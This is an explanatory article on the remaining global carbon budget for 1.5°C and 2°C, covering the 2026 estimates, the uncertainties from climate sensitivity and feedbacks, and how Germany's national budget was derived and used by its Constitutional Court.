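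Forster and colleagues list four possible explanations under investigation: errors in the observations, a faster loss of aerosol cooling than estimated, a higher climate sensitivity, and changes in cloud patterns. More than one could be right. Errors in the observations would leave the carbon budget unchanged. If aerosol cooling is declining faster than estimated, warming from other gases and aerosols leaves less of the permitted warming for CO2. A higher sensitivity would raise TCRE and reduce the budget at every temperature limit.

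A 2026 satellite study found that a decline in low cloud contributed substantially to the growing imbalance, but the cause of that decline is difficult to determine. If the clouds are thinning because the ocean is warmer, they will thin further as warming continues, which means a higher sensitivity. If they are thinning because the air is cleaner, the effect should level off once sulphur emissions stop falling. If the decline is a natural fluctuation, it would reverse. Scientists have also not yet explained why the imbalance rose rapidly in 2023 and 2024.

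More years of data should help distinguish between these explanations, if the measurements continue. Space agencies are retiring the satellites that track the imbalance, and the network of ocean instruments depends on insecure project funding.

### Warming after emissions stop

Higher sensitivity could also affect the zero emissions commitment (ZEC). In the calculation above, 60% of the eventual warming has occurred by the time CO2 reaches double its starting level if the sensitivity is 3°C, but only half if it is 4.5°C. More delayed warming remains at the higher sensitivity, and the ocean and land would have to absorb more CO2 to offset it. All else being equal, a higher sensitivity that raises the TCRE should therefore also raise the ZEC.

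The main evidence on the ZEC comes from *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, a 2020 comparison of 18 climate models by Andrew MacDougall and colleagues. Half of the models were full Earth system models and half were simpler models of intermediate complexity. In the main experiment, the CO2 concentration rose by 1% a year until total emissions reached 1,000 GtC. Emissions then stopped, and the modellers compared the temperature fifty years later with the temperature when emissions stopped.

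The average temperature change was −0.07°C, but individual models ranged from −0.36°C to +0.29°C. At the central TCRE, the budget would be about 800 GtCO2 larger than under the IPCC's central assumption if the coolest result were right, and about 640 GtCO2 smaller if the warmest were. The standard deviation was 0.19°C, the same as the IPCC's margin for the ZEC. The models differ in how quickly the ocean and land keep removing CO2, and in how much the surface warms as the ocean takes up less heat.

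The abrupt stop is also unrealistic. Emissions just before it are around 20 GtC a year, about twice the real rate. Benjamin Sanderson and colleagues (2025) set up a newer comparison, flat10MIP, in which models emit a constant 10 GtC a year for a hundred years. This gives the same total of 1,000 GtC at a rate close to today's. In one version emissions then stop, and in another they decline steadily until people remove 10 GtC a year. Modellers can calculate TCRE, the ZEC and the response to CO2 removal from one set of experiments, so differences in the emission path no longer affect the comparison between models.

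A ZEC of 0.1°C is well within the range of the 2020 results, and each 0.1°C corresponds to 222 GtCO2. If the climate warms by that much after net zero, the even-chance budget for 1.5°C, counted from the start of 2026, falls from 130 GtCO2 to about −90 GtCO2. If it cools by 0.1°C early enough to lower peak warming, the budget rises to about 350 GtCO2.

### Permafrost, fires and weaker sinks

Some of the CO2 that enters the air comes from sources other than people. The annual update deducts just 7 GtCO2 for Earth system feedbacks from its 2026 budget for 1.5°C. This is the IPCC's 26 GtCO2 per degree of warming, multiplied by the 0.26°C between average human-induced warming in 2016–2025 and the limit. This is a net figure, so individual processes could have much larger effects.

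Permafrost is frozen ground that contains plant remains. When it thaws, microbes break these down and release CO2 and methane. The IPCC reported a model range of 14 to 175 GtCO2 per degree of warming, which corresponds to about 4 to 45 GtCO2 by the time warming reaches 1.5°C and 11 to 133 GtCO2 by 2°C. These amounts cover only this century's response. Forster and colleagues also cite a study that found wetlands released 6 to 7 million tonnes more methane a year in 2010–2019 than in the previous decade, mostly because of rising temperatures.

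Fires release carbon that forests and peat had stored. Chantelle Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Fire weakens land carbon sinks before 1.5°C*, used a model that includes the interaction between fire and vegetation, which most models behind carbon budgets leave out. They estimated that fires reduce the remaining budget by 25 GtCO2 for 1.5°C and by 64 GtCO2 for 2°C, about 5% in each case. Fire had already begun to reduce global carbon storage noticeably at about 1.07°C of warming.

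The data on fires are also uncertain. In their reply to a reviewer, Forster and colleagues note that carbon emissions from fires are 66% higher in the latest version of a widely used database than in the earlier one. Vegetation regrows after many fires and reabsorbs much of the CO2, so the amount that stays in the air does not necessarily rise by 66%.

Climate change also weakens the land and ocean sinks. The Global Carbon Project estimated in 2025 that this effect accounts for about 8% of the rise in atmospheric CO2 since 1960. The models behind TCRE already include some weakening, so the budget shrinks only if the sinks weaken more than those models assume. If 59% of emissions stayed in the air instead of 53%, a difference within the IPCC's margin of uncertainty, TCRE would rise to 0.50°C per 1,000 GtCO2.

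The next table compares approximate reductions, in GtCO2, in the even-chance budgets. The figures for fire are for budgets from around 2020, and the others are for budgets from 2026.

| Change in the assumptions | 1.5°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon from permafrost | 4–45 | 11–133 |
| Carbon from fires | 25 | 64 |
| 59% of CO2 stays in the air | 35 | 125 |
| Climate sensitivity of 4.5°C | 70 | 250 |
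| ZEC of +0.1°C | 222 | 222 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. For example, carbon from permafrost and fires also raises the share of human emissions that appears to stay in the air. For 1.5°C, the ZEC matters most by far. Little warming remains before 1.5°C for permafrost and fires to respond to, although they receive more public attention.

### Budgets below zero

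Forster and colleagues base their main 2026 budgets on uncertainty in TCRE alone, as the IPCC did, and the budgets for limits from 1.5°C to 2°C are all positive. In their supplement, they also calculate a version that includes uncertainty in the ZEC. They report that ZEC uncertainty, together with uncertainty about other emissions and missing feedbacks, makes the budget negative for low temperature limits at high likelihoods. A negative budget means the world has already emitted too much CO2 to stay within the limit at that likelihood.

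The 2026 estimate starts from average warming of 1.24°C in 2016–2025 and adds 0.10°C for other gases and aerosols. Emissions since the middle of that decade, together with feedbacks, come to about 220 GtCO2, which adds another 0.10°C. If all CO2 emissions had stopped at the start of 2026, warming would be expected to peak at about 1.44°C, only 0.06°C below the 1.5°C limit.

For so few tonnes, the uncertainty in TCRE is only 0.04°C, and with that uncertainty alone the chance of staying within 1.5°C would be over 90%. Including the ZEC's uncertainty of 0.19°C reduces the chance to about 62%. Since even an immediate stop to emissions doesn't give a 67% chance, the budget for that likelihood must be negative. By the same method, it would be around −50 GtCO2, and the budget for an 83% likelihood would be around −270 GtCO2.

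Some of the 2°C budget remains even after accounting for these uncertainties. With about 0.2°C set aside for other gases and aerosols, including the ZEC lowers the 83% budget from roughly 670 to 520 GtCO2, or about twelve years of emissions at the 2025 rate.

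## The 2026 estimates of 130 and 150 billion tonnes

Two central estimates of the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C came out in 2026. Forster and colleagues gave 130 GtCO2 in June, and the Global Carbon Project gave 150 GtCO2 in November. The two groups calculate the budget differently, and their figures probably start a year apart. The budget itself did not grow in the five months between the estimates, during which people emitted almost 20 GtCO2.

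### The June calculation

Forster and colleagues use the IPCC's formula with newer inputs. They take warming to date as the average human-induced warming over 2016–2025. The middle of that decade is the start of 2021, so they subtract emissions from 2021 through 2025.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Temperature limit | 1.50°C |
| Minus warming to 2016–2025 | 1.24°C |
| Minus future non-CO2 warming | 0.10°C |
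| Warming left for CO2 | 0.16°C |
| Divided by 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2 | 356 GtCO2 |
| Minus emissions 2021–2025 | 213 GtCO2 |
| Minus feedbacks | 7 GtCO2 |
| Remaining from the start of 2026 | 136 GtCO2 |

The published figure is 130 GtCO2, although 136 would round to 140. Forster and colleagues presumably used more decimal places than they printed, since another 0.003°C of warming would lower the result to 129, which rounds to 130.

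Each 0.01°C of warming corresponds to 22 GtCO2, which is now a sixth of the budget. The likely range for warming in 2016–2025 is 1.0°C to 1.5°C. If warming was at the top of that range, no budget was left before the calculation began.

These are the budgets for 1.5°C at every published likelihood, with the time each would last at 42 GtCO2 a year:

| Likelihood of staying within 1.5°C | Budget from the start of 2026 (GtCO2) | Years at the 2025 rate | Runs out |
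|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 480 | 11.4 | 2037 |
| 17% | 340 | 8.1 | early 2034 |
| 33% | 210 | 5.0 | end of 2030 |
| 50% | 130 | 3.1 | early 2029 |
| 67% | 80 | 1.9 | late 2027 |
| 83% | 30 | 0.7 | September 2026 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.2 | March 2026 |

By the time the Global Carbon Project published its figure on 10 November, people had emitted roughly 37 GtCO2 since the start of the year, so the budgets for the 83% and 90% likelihoods were already used up. As in the IPCC's table, these likelihoods account only for uncertainty in TCRE.

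The choice of likelihood matters much more than it did in 2021, when the IPCC's 83% budget was three-fifths of its 50% budget. It is now less than a quarter. Counted from the start of 2021, the budgets are about 350 GtCO2 at 50% and 250 GtCO2 at 83%. Subtracting the same 220 GtCO2 from both leaves 130 and 30. The gap in tonnes stays the same while the budgets shrink, so it is a larger share of what remains, even though TCRE is no more uncertain than before.

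### Where 370 billion tonnes went

The IPCC's even-chance budget was 500 GtCO2 from the start of 2020. The estimate has therefore fallen by 370 GtCO2, for reasons that Forster and colleagues itemise:

| Cause | Reduction (GtCO2) | Emitted or re-estimated |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions 2020–2025 | about 250 | Emitted |
| Newer models of aerosols and other gases | about 100 | Re-estimated |
| Newer emission scenarios | about 10 | Re-estimated |
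| More warming than expected in recent years | a few tens | Re-estimated |

The items add up to slightly more than 370 because they are rounded. About two-thirds of the fall is CO2 that people emitted. The other third, some 120 GtCO2, comes from new estimates, mostly the 2023 aerosol revision. The last row is a mixed case because it reflects real warming that differed from what was expected.

A government that planned around 500 GtCO2 in 2020 would have expected 250 GtCO2 to be left at the start of 2026, after subtracting the world's emissions in between. The lower 2026 estimate was 130 GtCO2, because re-estimates had removed almost half of the expected remainder.

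This division is hard to see in the formula. Between the 2021 and 2026 calculations, warming to date rose from 1.07°C to 1.24°C. At the central TCRE, that 0.17°C corresponds to about 380 GtCO2, nearly the whole fall in the budget. Both calculations use 0.10°C for future non-CO2 warming, and their deductions for feedbacks and recent emissions are almost identical.

But the midpoints of the two decades are six years apart, and people emitted about 250 GtCO2 in between, enough to cause 0.11°C of warming. The remaining 0.06°C must have come mostly from other gases and from the loss of aerosol cooling. If the IPCC's projection of 0.10°C from these sources had been right, only 0.04°C would still be to come. Forster and colleagues still expect 0.10°C. The extra 0.06°C reduces the budget by about 130 GtCO2, close to the 120 GtCO2 of re-estimates in the table. A line-by-line comparison of the two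 calculations would miss this, because the same 0.10°C appears in both.

Re-estimates can also enlarge a budget. The previous edition of the annual update gave 130 GtCO2 from the start of 2025, and this one gives 130 GtCO2 from the start of 2026, although people emitted about 42 GtCO2 during 2025. Climate Change Tracker's web page for these data, *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), explains that estimated human-induced warming rose less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. The rise was smaller partly because a new version of a temperature dataset slightly lowered estimates of past temperatures.

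At the central TCRE, 42 GtCO2, a year of global emissions, corresponds to 0.02°C of warming. A change of that size in a quantity whose likely range is half a degree wide was therefore enough to offset those emissions and leave the headline budget unchanged. Without the emissions, the new budget would have been larger.

### The November figure

*Global Carbon Budget 2026*, the latest edition of the Global Carbon Project's annual report, is a preprint by a large team led by Pierre Friedlingstein of the University of Exeter. It puts total CO2 emissions in 2025 at 42.8 ± 3.2 GtCO2. The project's accompanying announcement, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, projects 43.3 GtCO2 for 2026 and gives the remaining budget for 1.5°C as "now" 150 GtCO2, less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

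The announcement gives no start date or likelihood for the 150 GtCO2 estimate. The previous edition stated a likelihood of 50%. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists budgets of 170 GtCO2 for 1.5°C, 525 for 1.7°C and 1,055 for 2°C.

The comparison depends heavily on the missing start date. If the 150 GtCO2 counts from the start of 2026, it is 20 GtCO2 above the June figure, or about half a year of emissions. If it counts from the start of 2027, subtracting the 43 GtCO2 projected for 2026 reduces the June figure to 87 GtCO2, and the gap widens to 63 GtCO2.

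The later date is more likely. "Now", in an announcement from November, fits the start of 2027 better than a date ten months earlier. A simple calculation also points that way. Suppose the Global Carbon Project averages two budgets, the IPCC's from 2021 and the latest one from the annual indicator update, after subtracting emissions up to the coming January. In GtCO2, this gives:

| | 2025 edition, from the start of 2026 | 2026 edition, from the start of 2027 |
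|---|---|---|
| IPCC budget of 2021, minus later emissions | 250 | 207 |
| Latest indicator budget, minus later emissions | 88 | 87 |
| Average | 169 | 147 |
| Published budget | 170 | 150 |

Both editions match after rounding. With a start date of January 2026, the same average for the new edition would be 190 GtCO2, not 150. The averaging is an inference from the numbers, since the announcement does not describe it, but it would also explain why the published budget fell by only 20 GtCO2 in a year when people emitted more than twice that amount. The IPCC half of the average fell by a full year of emissions, while the indicator half barely fell because of the small revision in warming.

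Differences in the underlying data are too small to explain the gap. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the new edition raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by around 0.3 GtCO2 a year, largely because researchers now think cement reabsorbs less CO2 from the air than they had assumed. This adds about 2 GtCO2 over the six years since the start of 2020. The starting temperature seems to be the same. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *全球增溫控在1.5度內 碳預算估不到4年耗盡* (2026), gives the Global Carbon Project's figure for human-induced warming in 2025 as 1.37°C, the same value as in the June paper.

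If the inference is right, the gap of 63 GtCO2 is about half of the roughly 120 GtCO2 of re-estimates since 2021, because half of the average still uses the older calculation. In that case, the November figure would not mean that scientists have become more optimistic since June.

On that reading, the June figure is the better guide to current evidence, since the average gives equal weight to inputs that scientists have since replaced. But Forster and colleagues base their main budget on MAGICC alone, and when Lamboll and colleagues averaged MAGICC's results with FaIR's in 2023, the budget for 1.5°C rose by 59 GtCO2. Adding that to 87 GtCO2 gives 146 GtCO2, so a budget of about 150 GtCO2 from the start of 2027 is defensible on current models, even if the Global Carbon Project arrived at it another way.

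### Running out and reaching 1.5°C

At 42 GtCO2 a year, the June budget of 130 GtCO2 lasts a little over three years, until early 2029. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also projects that the even-chance budget will be gone by 2029. If the November budget starts in 2027, it would last three and a half years at the 2026 rate, until mid-2030.

The rate of warming gives a separate estimate of when 1.5°C will be reached. Human-induced warming was 1.37°C in 2025 and has been rising by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, the remaining 0.13°C would take just under five years, which is why Forster and colleagues expect human-induced warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030. The likely range for the rate, 0.2°C to 0.4°C per decade, would put the date between late 2028 and the start of 2032, before allowing for any error in the 1.37°C.

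The June budget runs out about a year before warming reaches the limit. The dates differ because the budget reserves some of the permitted warming for other gases and aerosols, whose effect is partly still to come. The warming date assumes that CO2 emissions and all other influences on temperature continue at their recent rates.

The size of that reserve accounts for the gap. From the start of 2021 until the budget runs out in early 2029, people would emit 213 + 130 = 343 GtCO2, causing about 0.15°C of warming. Adding that to 1.24°C gives 1.39°C. On the recent trend, total human-induced warming in early 2029 would be about 1.47°C, so other gases and the loss of aerosol cooling would by then have contributed about 0.07°C or 0.08°C of their 0.10°C. The remaining 0.03°C would take about another year at 0.27°C per decade, so warming would reach 1.5°C in 2030.

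The zero emissions commitment could move the two dates further apart. If CO2 already in the air causes more warming after emissions stop, the real budget runs out before 2029, but the date when warming passes 1.5°C on the current trend hardly changes. Cooling after net zero would make the budget larger, so it would run out later.

"Three years left" can also suggest that emissions could continue at the present rate for three years and then stop overnight. If emissions had instead fallen in a straight line to net zero from the start of 2026, 130 GtCO2 would have lasted twice as long, until early 2032. Annual emissions would have had to fall by almost 7 GtCO2 each year, more than half of China's current fossil emissions.

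Total CO2 emissions rose to a record in 2026 because emissions from land use increased, mainly from peat fires and damaged forests in south-east Asia. Fossil emissions probably fell by 0.4%, though Carbon Brief gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. It attributes the decline largely to lower oil use after the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. If emissions fell in a straight line from the start of 2027, they would have to reach zero around the start of 2031, with cuts of almost 11 GtCO2 a year.

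### After the budget is spent

Warming is normally still below the limit on the day a budget runs out, as the dates above show. Any further net CO2 then raises the expected peak above the limit or, for budgets at higher likelihoods, leaves too small a safety margin. When the 83% budget ran out in September 2026, staying within 1.5°C was still possible, but any further net CO2 would put the chance of doing so below 83%, counting only the uncertainty in TCRE.

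A budget becomes negative when people keep emitting after it is spent, or when a new estimate lowers it by more than was left. Its size is then the net amount of CO2 that people would have to remove from the air to return to the limit at the stated likelihood. For example, the June inputs give a budget of roughly −50 GtCO2 for a 67% chance once the uncertainty in the ZEC is included, so people would have to remove about 50 GtCO2 more than they emit from then on. Governments sharing out such a budget would be dividing an obligation to remove CO2.

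In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) called overshoot, a temporary breach of 1.5°C, "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), by the news agency dpa-AFX, gives figures from UNEP's annual report on the gap between promised and necessary emission cuts. To bring warming back to 1.5°C or lower at the end of the century, greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall from 2025 levels by 18% by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 69% by 2040. If countries carried out all their planned measures, emissions would fall by at most 8% by 2030 and 15% by 2035.

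How far warming overshoots 1.5°C depends mostly on how much CO2 people emit before net zero. If emissions fell in a straight line from the start of 2026 to zero at the start of 2050, they would total about 500 GtCO2. That matches the June paper's budget for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C, so the overshoot would be around 0.2°C.

At the central TCRE, each 0.1°C of cooling requires the net removal of about 222 GtCO2, so 0.2°C requires about 440 GtCO2. Spread over the second half of the century, that is almost 9 GtCO2 a year, in addition to the removals needed to offset any remaining emissions.

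Removing 222 GtCO2 is far beyond present capacity. The Global Carbon Project estimates that newer removal methods, which exclude planting trees, offset less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions in a year. Half an hour of fossil emissions is about 2 million tonnes, so at that pace the removal would take roughly 100,000 years. Forest planting and regrowth permanently remove much more, about 1.9 GtCO2 a year, which is half of the 3.8 GtCO2 that permanent deforestation releases. But that uptake is already part of today's net emissions, so only additional forest growth would help, and forests need land and can burn.

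The figure of 222 GtCO2 per 0.1°C is uncertain, and varies from about 160 to 370 GtCO2 across the likely range of TCRE. If TCRE is high, the same emissions cause a larger overshoot, but each tonne removed should also cool the planet more. The opposite holds if TCRE is low.

All of this assumes that removing a tonne cools the planet by as much as emitting a tonne warmed it. Forster and colleagues consider that a fair approximation for small overshoots but a poorer one for large ones. As removal lowers atmospheric CO2, the ocean and land release some of the carbon they had absorbed, though not necessarily at the same rate. The deep ocean also slowly releases heat stored during the warmer period. In one set of simulations that Canadell and colleagues cite, warming nevertheless stayed proportional to cumulative emissions for overshoots of up to about 300 GtC, or 1,100 GtCO2. The roughly 440 GtCO2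 needed to return from 1.7°C is well within that range.

Thawing permafrost would add to the CO2 that people have to remove. The IPCC's range implies that an extra 0.2°C of warming would release about 3 to 35 GtCO2, and thawed soil does not take that carbon back within decades when the temperature falls. The further emissions exceed the budget, the less likely it is that removing an amount equal to the excess would bring warming back to 1.5°C.

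## Germany's budget for "well below 2°C"

The budget for 1.5°C is nearly gone, but the Paris Agreement also has a less ambitious goal of holding warming "well below" 2°C, which allows more emissions. Advisers to the German government based a national budget on this goal in 2020, and the country's Federal Constitutional Court used that budget in 2021. The advisers first had to choose a temperature and a likelihood, because the Agreement specifies neither.

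### What "well below" means in tonnes

Forster and colleagues published these budgets in June 2026, in GtCO2 from the start of 2026:

| Limit | 10% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7°C | 1,210 | 930 | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 | 250 |
| 1.8°C | 1,570 | 1,220 | 870 | 680 | 550 | 430 | 370 |
| 1.9°C | 1,940 | 1,510 | 1,090 | 860 | 700 | 560 | 480 |
| 2.0°C | 2,300 | 1,800 | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 600 |

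The percentages are likelihoods of staying within the limit and, as for 1.5°C, cover only the uncertainty in TCRE.

A government could defend several of these entries as "well below 2°C". It could keep 2°C as the limit and require a higher chance of staying below it, or choose a lower limit. The next table compares seven such readings. The third column gives the warming that each budget gives an even chance of staying below, interpolated from the 50% budgets. The last column gives the start of the year in which global CO2 emissions would reach net zero if they fell in a straight line from 42 GtCO2 a year.

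| Reading | Budget (GtCO2) | Warming at even odds | Net zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C at 67% | 860 | 1.90°C | 2067 |
| 2°C at 83% | 690 | 1.81°C | 2059 |
| 1.8°C at 50% | 680 | 1.80°C | 2058 |
| 2°C at 90% | 600 | 1.76°C | 2055 |
| 1.8°C at 67% | 550 | 1.73°C | 2052 |
| 1.7°C at 50% | 500 | 1.70°C | 2050 |
| 1.7°C at 67% | 390 | 1.64°C | 2045 |

The largest budget is more than twice the smallest. The difference of 470 GtCO2 equals eleven years of emissions at the 2025 rate and moves the net-zero date by 22 years. Most of the difference comes from the choice of temperature. Lowering the limit from 2°C to 1.7°C at a fixed likelihood of 67% reduces the budget by the full 470 GtCO2, whereas raising the likelihood for 2°C from 67% to 90% reduces it by 260 GtCO2.

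The carbon budget for an 83% chance of staying below 2°C is almost the same as the budget for a 50% chance of staying below 1.8°C.

The first reading is hard to reconcile with the Agreement's wording. If people emitted 860 GtCO2, warming would be as likely to peak above 1.9°C as below it, and the chance of exceeding 2°C would be one in three. The real chance is probably higher, because this estimate excludes the zero emissions commitment.

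### The readings in use

That first reading is nevertheless common. Scientists usually pair 2°C with a likelihood of 67% and 1.5°C with 50%, according to *Pariser Klimaziele erreichen mit dem CO2-Budget* (2020), the report in which the German Advisory Council on the Environment (SRU) calculated Germany's budget.

The IPCC used the same pairings in 2022 when it sorted emission scenarios into categories. Scenarios in category C3 keep warming below 2°C with a likelihood above 67%. Those in C1 and C2 have a better than even chance of warming below 1.5°C in 2100, with little or no overshoot before then in C1 and a large overshoot in C2. None of the three categories corresponds exactly to "well below 2°C".

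Tibrewal, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent framework to assess the revision of climate pledges*, treat all three as possible interpretations of the Paris goal. In the first, warming peaks at 2°C and stays there; in the second, it peaks at 2°C and falls to 1.5°C by 2100; in the third, it never exceeds 1.5°C. They estimated that the pledges countries had made by the end of 2023 would lead to 1.96°C of warming by 2100, which would just satisfy the first interpretation. Meeting the second would also require newer removal methods, such as filtering CO2 from the air, to remove up to 24 GtCO2 a year late in the century. Even the fastest removal in the IPCC's scenarios would not be enough to meet the third.

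UNEP's October 2026 figures are for returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century, which is closest to the second interpretation. The 2024 edition of its report compared expected 2035 emissions with the levels needed for 1.5°C and for 2°C.

### From 800 billion tonnes to 6.7

The German government appoints the SRU's seven professors for four-year terms, but they work independently of it. In 2020 they wanted a standard for judging the country's climate targets, so they needed a single number for "well below 2°C".

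The SRU first considered what the Paris Agreement requires. Some legal scholars argue that it obliges countries to stay within 1.5°C. Most see a firm duty to stay well below 2°C and a weaker one to make efforts towards 1.5°C. The SRU concluded that the wording allows both views and used 1.75°C, midway between 1.5°C and 2°C. It called the likelihood of staying within that limit a normative decision and chose 67%, citing the constitutional principle of precaution. For a 67% chance of staying within 1.75°C, the IPCC's 2018 report gave a global budget of 800 GtCO2 from the start of 2018.

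The SRU then converted this into a German budget, using a method it set out most fully two years later in *Wie viel CO₂ darf Deutschland maximal noch ausstoßen?* (2022). It started with the global budget as of 2016, the year the Paris Agreement took effect, and gave Germany 1.1% of it, equal to Germany's share of the world's population that year. It then subtracted what Germany had emitted since.

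The calculation below uses the 2020 figures. The amounts for past emissions are approximate, and the German amount is inferred from the published result.

| Step | Value | Physics or decision |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature limit | 1.75°C | Decision |
| Likelihood | 67% | Decision |
| Global budget from 2018 | 800 GtCO2 | Physics, with some choices of method |
| Start of the division | 2016 | Decision |
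| Plus global emissions 2016–2017 | 84 GtCO2 | Measurement |
| Global budget from 2016 | 884 GtCO2 | Sum |
| Germany's share by population | 1.1% | Decision |
| German budget from 2016 | 9.7 GtCO2 | Product |
| Minus German emissions 2016–2019 | 3.0 GtCO2 | Measurement |
| German budget from 2020 | 6.7 GtCO2 | Result |

If Germany's emissions fell in a straight line from 2020, the 6.7 GtCO2 would run out in 2038. At the time, the government was aiming for neutrality by 2050.

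Each of the four decisions changes the result considerably. With a likelihood of 50% instead of 67%, the global budget would have been 1,040 GtCO2 and Germany's about 9.3 GtCO2. For a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C, the SRU calculated a German budget of 4.2 GtCO2.

The start date also affects Germany's budget, though it is easier to overlook. Germany emits much more than 1.1% of the world's CO2, so after the start date its budget shrinks proportionally faster than the global one. If the SRU had divided the global budget remaining in 2020 instead of 2016, Germany would have received about 7.9 GtCO2. An earlier start date would have left it with less.

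The SRU chose to divide the global budget by population, which no treaty prescribes. It wanted a rule that every country could apply without the shares adding up to more than the global budget. It considers the resulting 6.7 GtCO2 generous to Germany, because the calculation ignores the country's wealth and its emissions before 2016, and therefore calls this figure an upper limit.

Even the global budget, the step that counts as physics, depends on choices. The 800 GtCO2 figure is based on air temperature over both land and sea. Using water temperature at sea raised the 1.5°C budget by 150 GtCO2, and the same increase here would have given Germany about 1.7 GtCO2 more. The SRU also left out Earth system feedbacks of up to 100 GtCO2. Subtracting the full amount would have reduced Germany's budget by about 1.1 GtCO2.

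The German budget leaves out aviation, shipping and the CO2 that other countries emit to make goods for Germany. It covers only CO2, which accounts for 88% of Germany's greenhouse gas emissions. Farming mostly releases other gases, so the SRU says it needs separate targets.

### What the Constitutional Court did with the number

Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 set yearly emission limits for each sector of the economy up to 2030 but included few provisions for later years. Several groups of people, many of them young, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the Act did too little to protect them. In its decision of 24 March 2021, the Court discussed the SRU's budget at length.

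According to the SRU's account of the order, the government had objected to using a national carbon budget. It accepted the budget approach as a rough check on whether all countries' pledges add up to enough, but argued that international law does not provide for national budgets and that countries have never agreed how to divide the global one. It also considered the IPCC's estimates very uncertain. It therefore worked with percentage cuts in emissions, which it said international cooperation needs.

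The Court replied that percentage targets presuppose a budget and cannot replace it. Nobody can tell what temperature a 55% cut by 2030 would lead to without working out how much CO2 the whole path to neutrality would release and comparing that total with the limit. This answers the objection about uncertainty well, since doubt about the size of the budget applies equally to a target year or a percentage. It does not answer the objection about shares, because a government can accept that it needs a total and still dispute that 1.1% is the right proportion.

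The Court did not need to settle that dispute, because it did not treat 6.7 GtCO2 as a legal limit. It found the SRU's assumptions comprehensible and its calculation sound, but said that nobody could determine the remaining budget precisely enough for judges to test a law against the exact figure. Still, where science is uncertain and the damage could be irreversible, the legislature has a special duty of care and must take reliable signs of danger into account. The Court counted the IPCC's estimates, and what they imply for Germany, among those signs.

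The Court found that the emissions allowed by the Act would use up most of the 6.7 GtCO2 budget by 2030. Germany would then have to cut its remaining emissions very quickly. Almost everything people do still causes some CO2 emissions, so such cuts would severely restrict the freedom of those living in the 2030s. A rough estimate of the budget is enough for this argument. If the true budget were 8 GtCO2 instead of 6.7, more would be left in 2030, but still only a few years' worth of emissions.

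Because of the uncertainty, the Court let the 2030 target stand, but it found that the Act lacked sufficient rules for reducing emissions from 2031 onwards. SRU's *Pariser Klimaziele erreichen mit dem CO2-Budget* (2021), a web page published after the decision, quotes this finding. The Court gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to add the rules. It did not order the government to adopt a national budget, and the SRU reads the decision as allowing the government to calculate its own, using its own value judgements.

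Parliament amended the Act within months. It raised the target for 2030 from 55% to 65% below 1990 levels, added a target of 88% for 2040, and brought greenhouse gas neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

### The budget since the order

The SRU has recalculated the German budget for 1.75°C at 67% several times, using the same method with newer data:

| Published | Global estimate used | German budget (GtCO2) | Counted from |
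|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | IPCC 2018 | 6.7 | 2020 |
| 2022 | IPCC 2021 | 6.1 | 2022 |
| 2024, corrected | Annual update of 2023 | 3.8 | 2024 |
| 2025 | Annual update of 2025 | 2.5 | 2025 |

Germany's budget fell by only 0.6 GtCO2 between the first two calculations, although the country emitted about 1.3 GtCO2 in those two years. The IPCC had narrowed its range for TCRE, which raised the global budget at 67% by about 60 GtCO2 and Germany's share by about 0.6 GtCO2.

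The later figures fell faster than German emissions alone would explain. The most recent figure is in SRU's *Stellungnahme des Sachverständigenrats für Umweltfragen zu den Verfassungsbeschwerden* (2025), a statement to the Constitutional Court on new complaints about the Climate Change Act. Under the IPCC's 2021 global estimate, Germany would have had 3.6 GtCO2 left at the start of 2025. The newer global estimate, which includes the aerosol revision, lowered this to 2.5 GtCO2.

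Corrections to German data also reduced the budget. A national forest inventory found that the country's forests had changed from absorbing CO2 to releasing it, and officials raised their estimate of land-use emissions for 2018–2023 by a total of about 0.42 GtCO2. The SRU also made a smaller correction after finding a wrong formula in one of its spreadsheets in October 2024. Fixing the formula and changing the source for population figures lowered that year's budget from 3.9 to 3.8 GtCO2.

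Despite these revisions, the global budget behind the Court's figure of 6.7 GtCO2 is still close to the latest estimate. That budget was about 716 GtCO2 counted from 2020. In the June 2026 table, the midpoint between 1.7°C and 1.8°C at 67% is 470 GtCO2 from 2026, and adding the roughly 250 GtCO2 that people emitted from 2020 to 2025 gives 720 GtCO2. The agreement is partly luck, because the estimate rose in 2021, fell in 2023 and has since recovered a little, and these changes happened to cancel out.

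Applying the same steps to the June 2026 table gives Germany a budget of roughly 2.3 GtCO2 from the start of 2026, assuming it emitted about 0.6 GtCO2 in 2025. Across the seven readings of "well below 2°C" above, the German budget ranges from about 1.5 GtCO2 (1.7°C at 67%) to 6.6 GtCO2 (2°C at 67%). The largest German budget is more than four times the smallest, while the largest global budget is 2.2 times the smallest. The German range is proportionally wider because the calculation subtracts the same past emissions in every case, which reduces a small budget by a larger fraction.

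For 1.5°C, the German budget is already negative. Germany used up its share for a 67% likelihood in early 2023, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany has used up its "fair share" of CO2 emissions*, and by the start of 2025 it had exceeded its share for a 50% likelihood by 1.3 GtCO2. This result also depends on the start date. Dividing the 127 GtCO2 that remained globally at the start of 2025, rather than the budget from 2016, would leave Germany 1.4 GtCO2. Whether Germany has exceeded its budget therefore depends partly on whether it is held responsible for its emissions since 2016.

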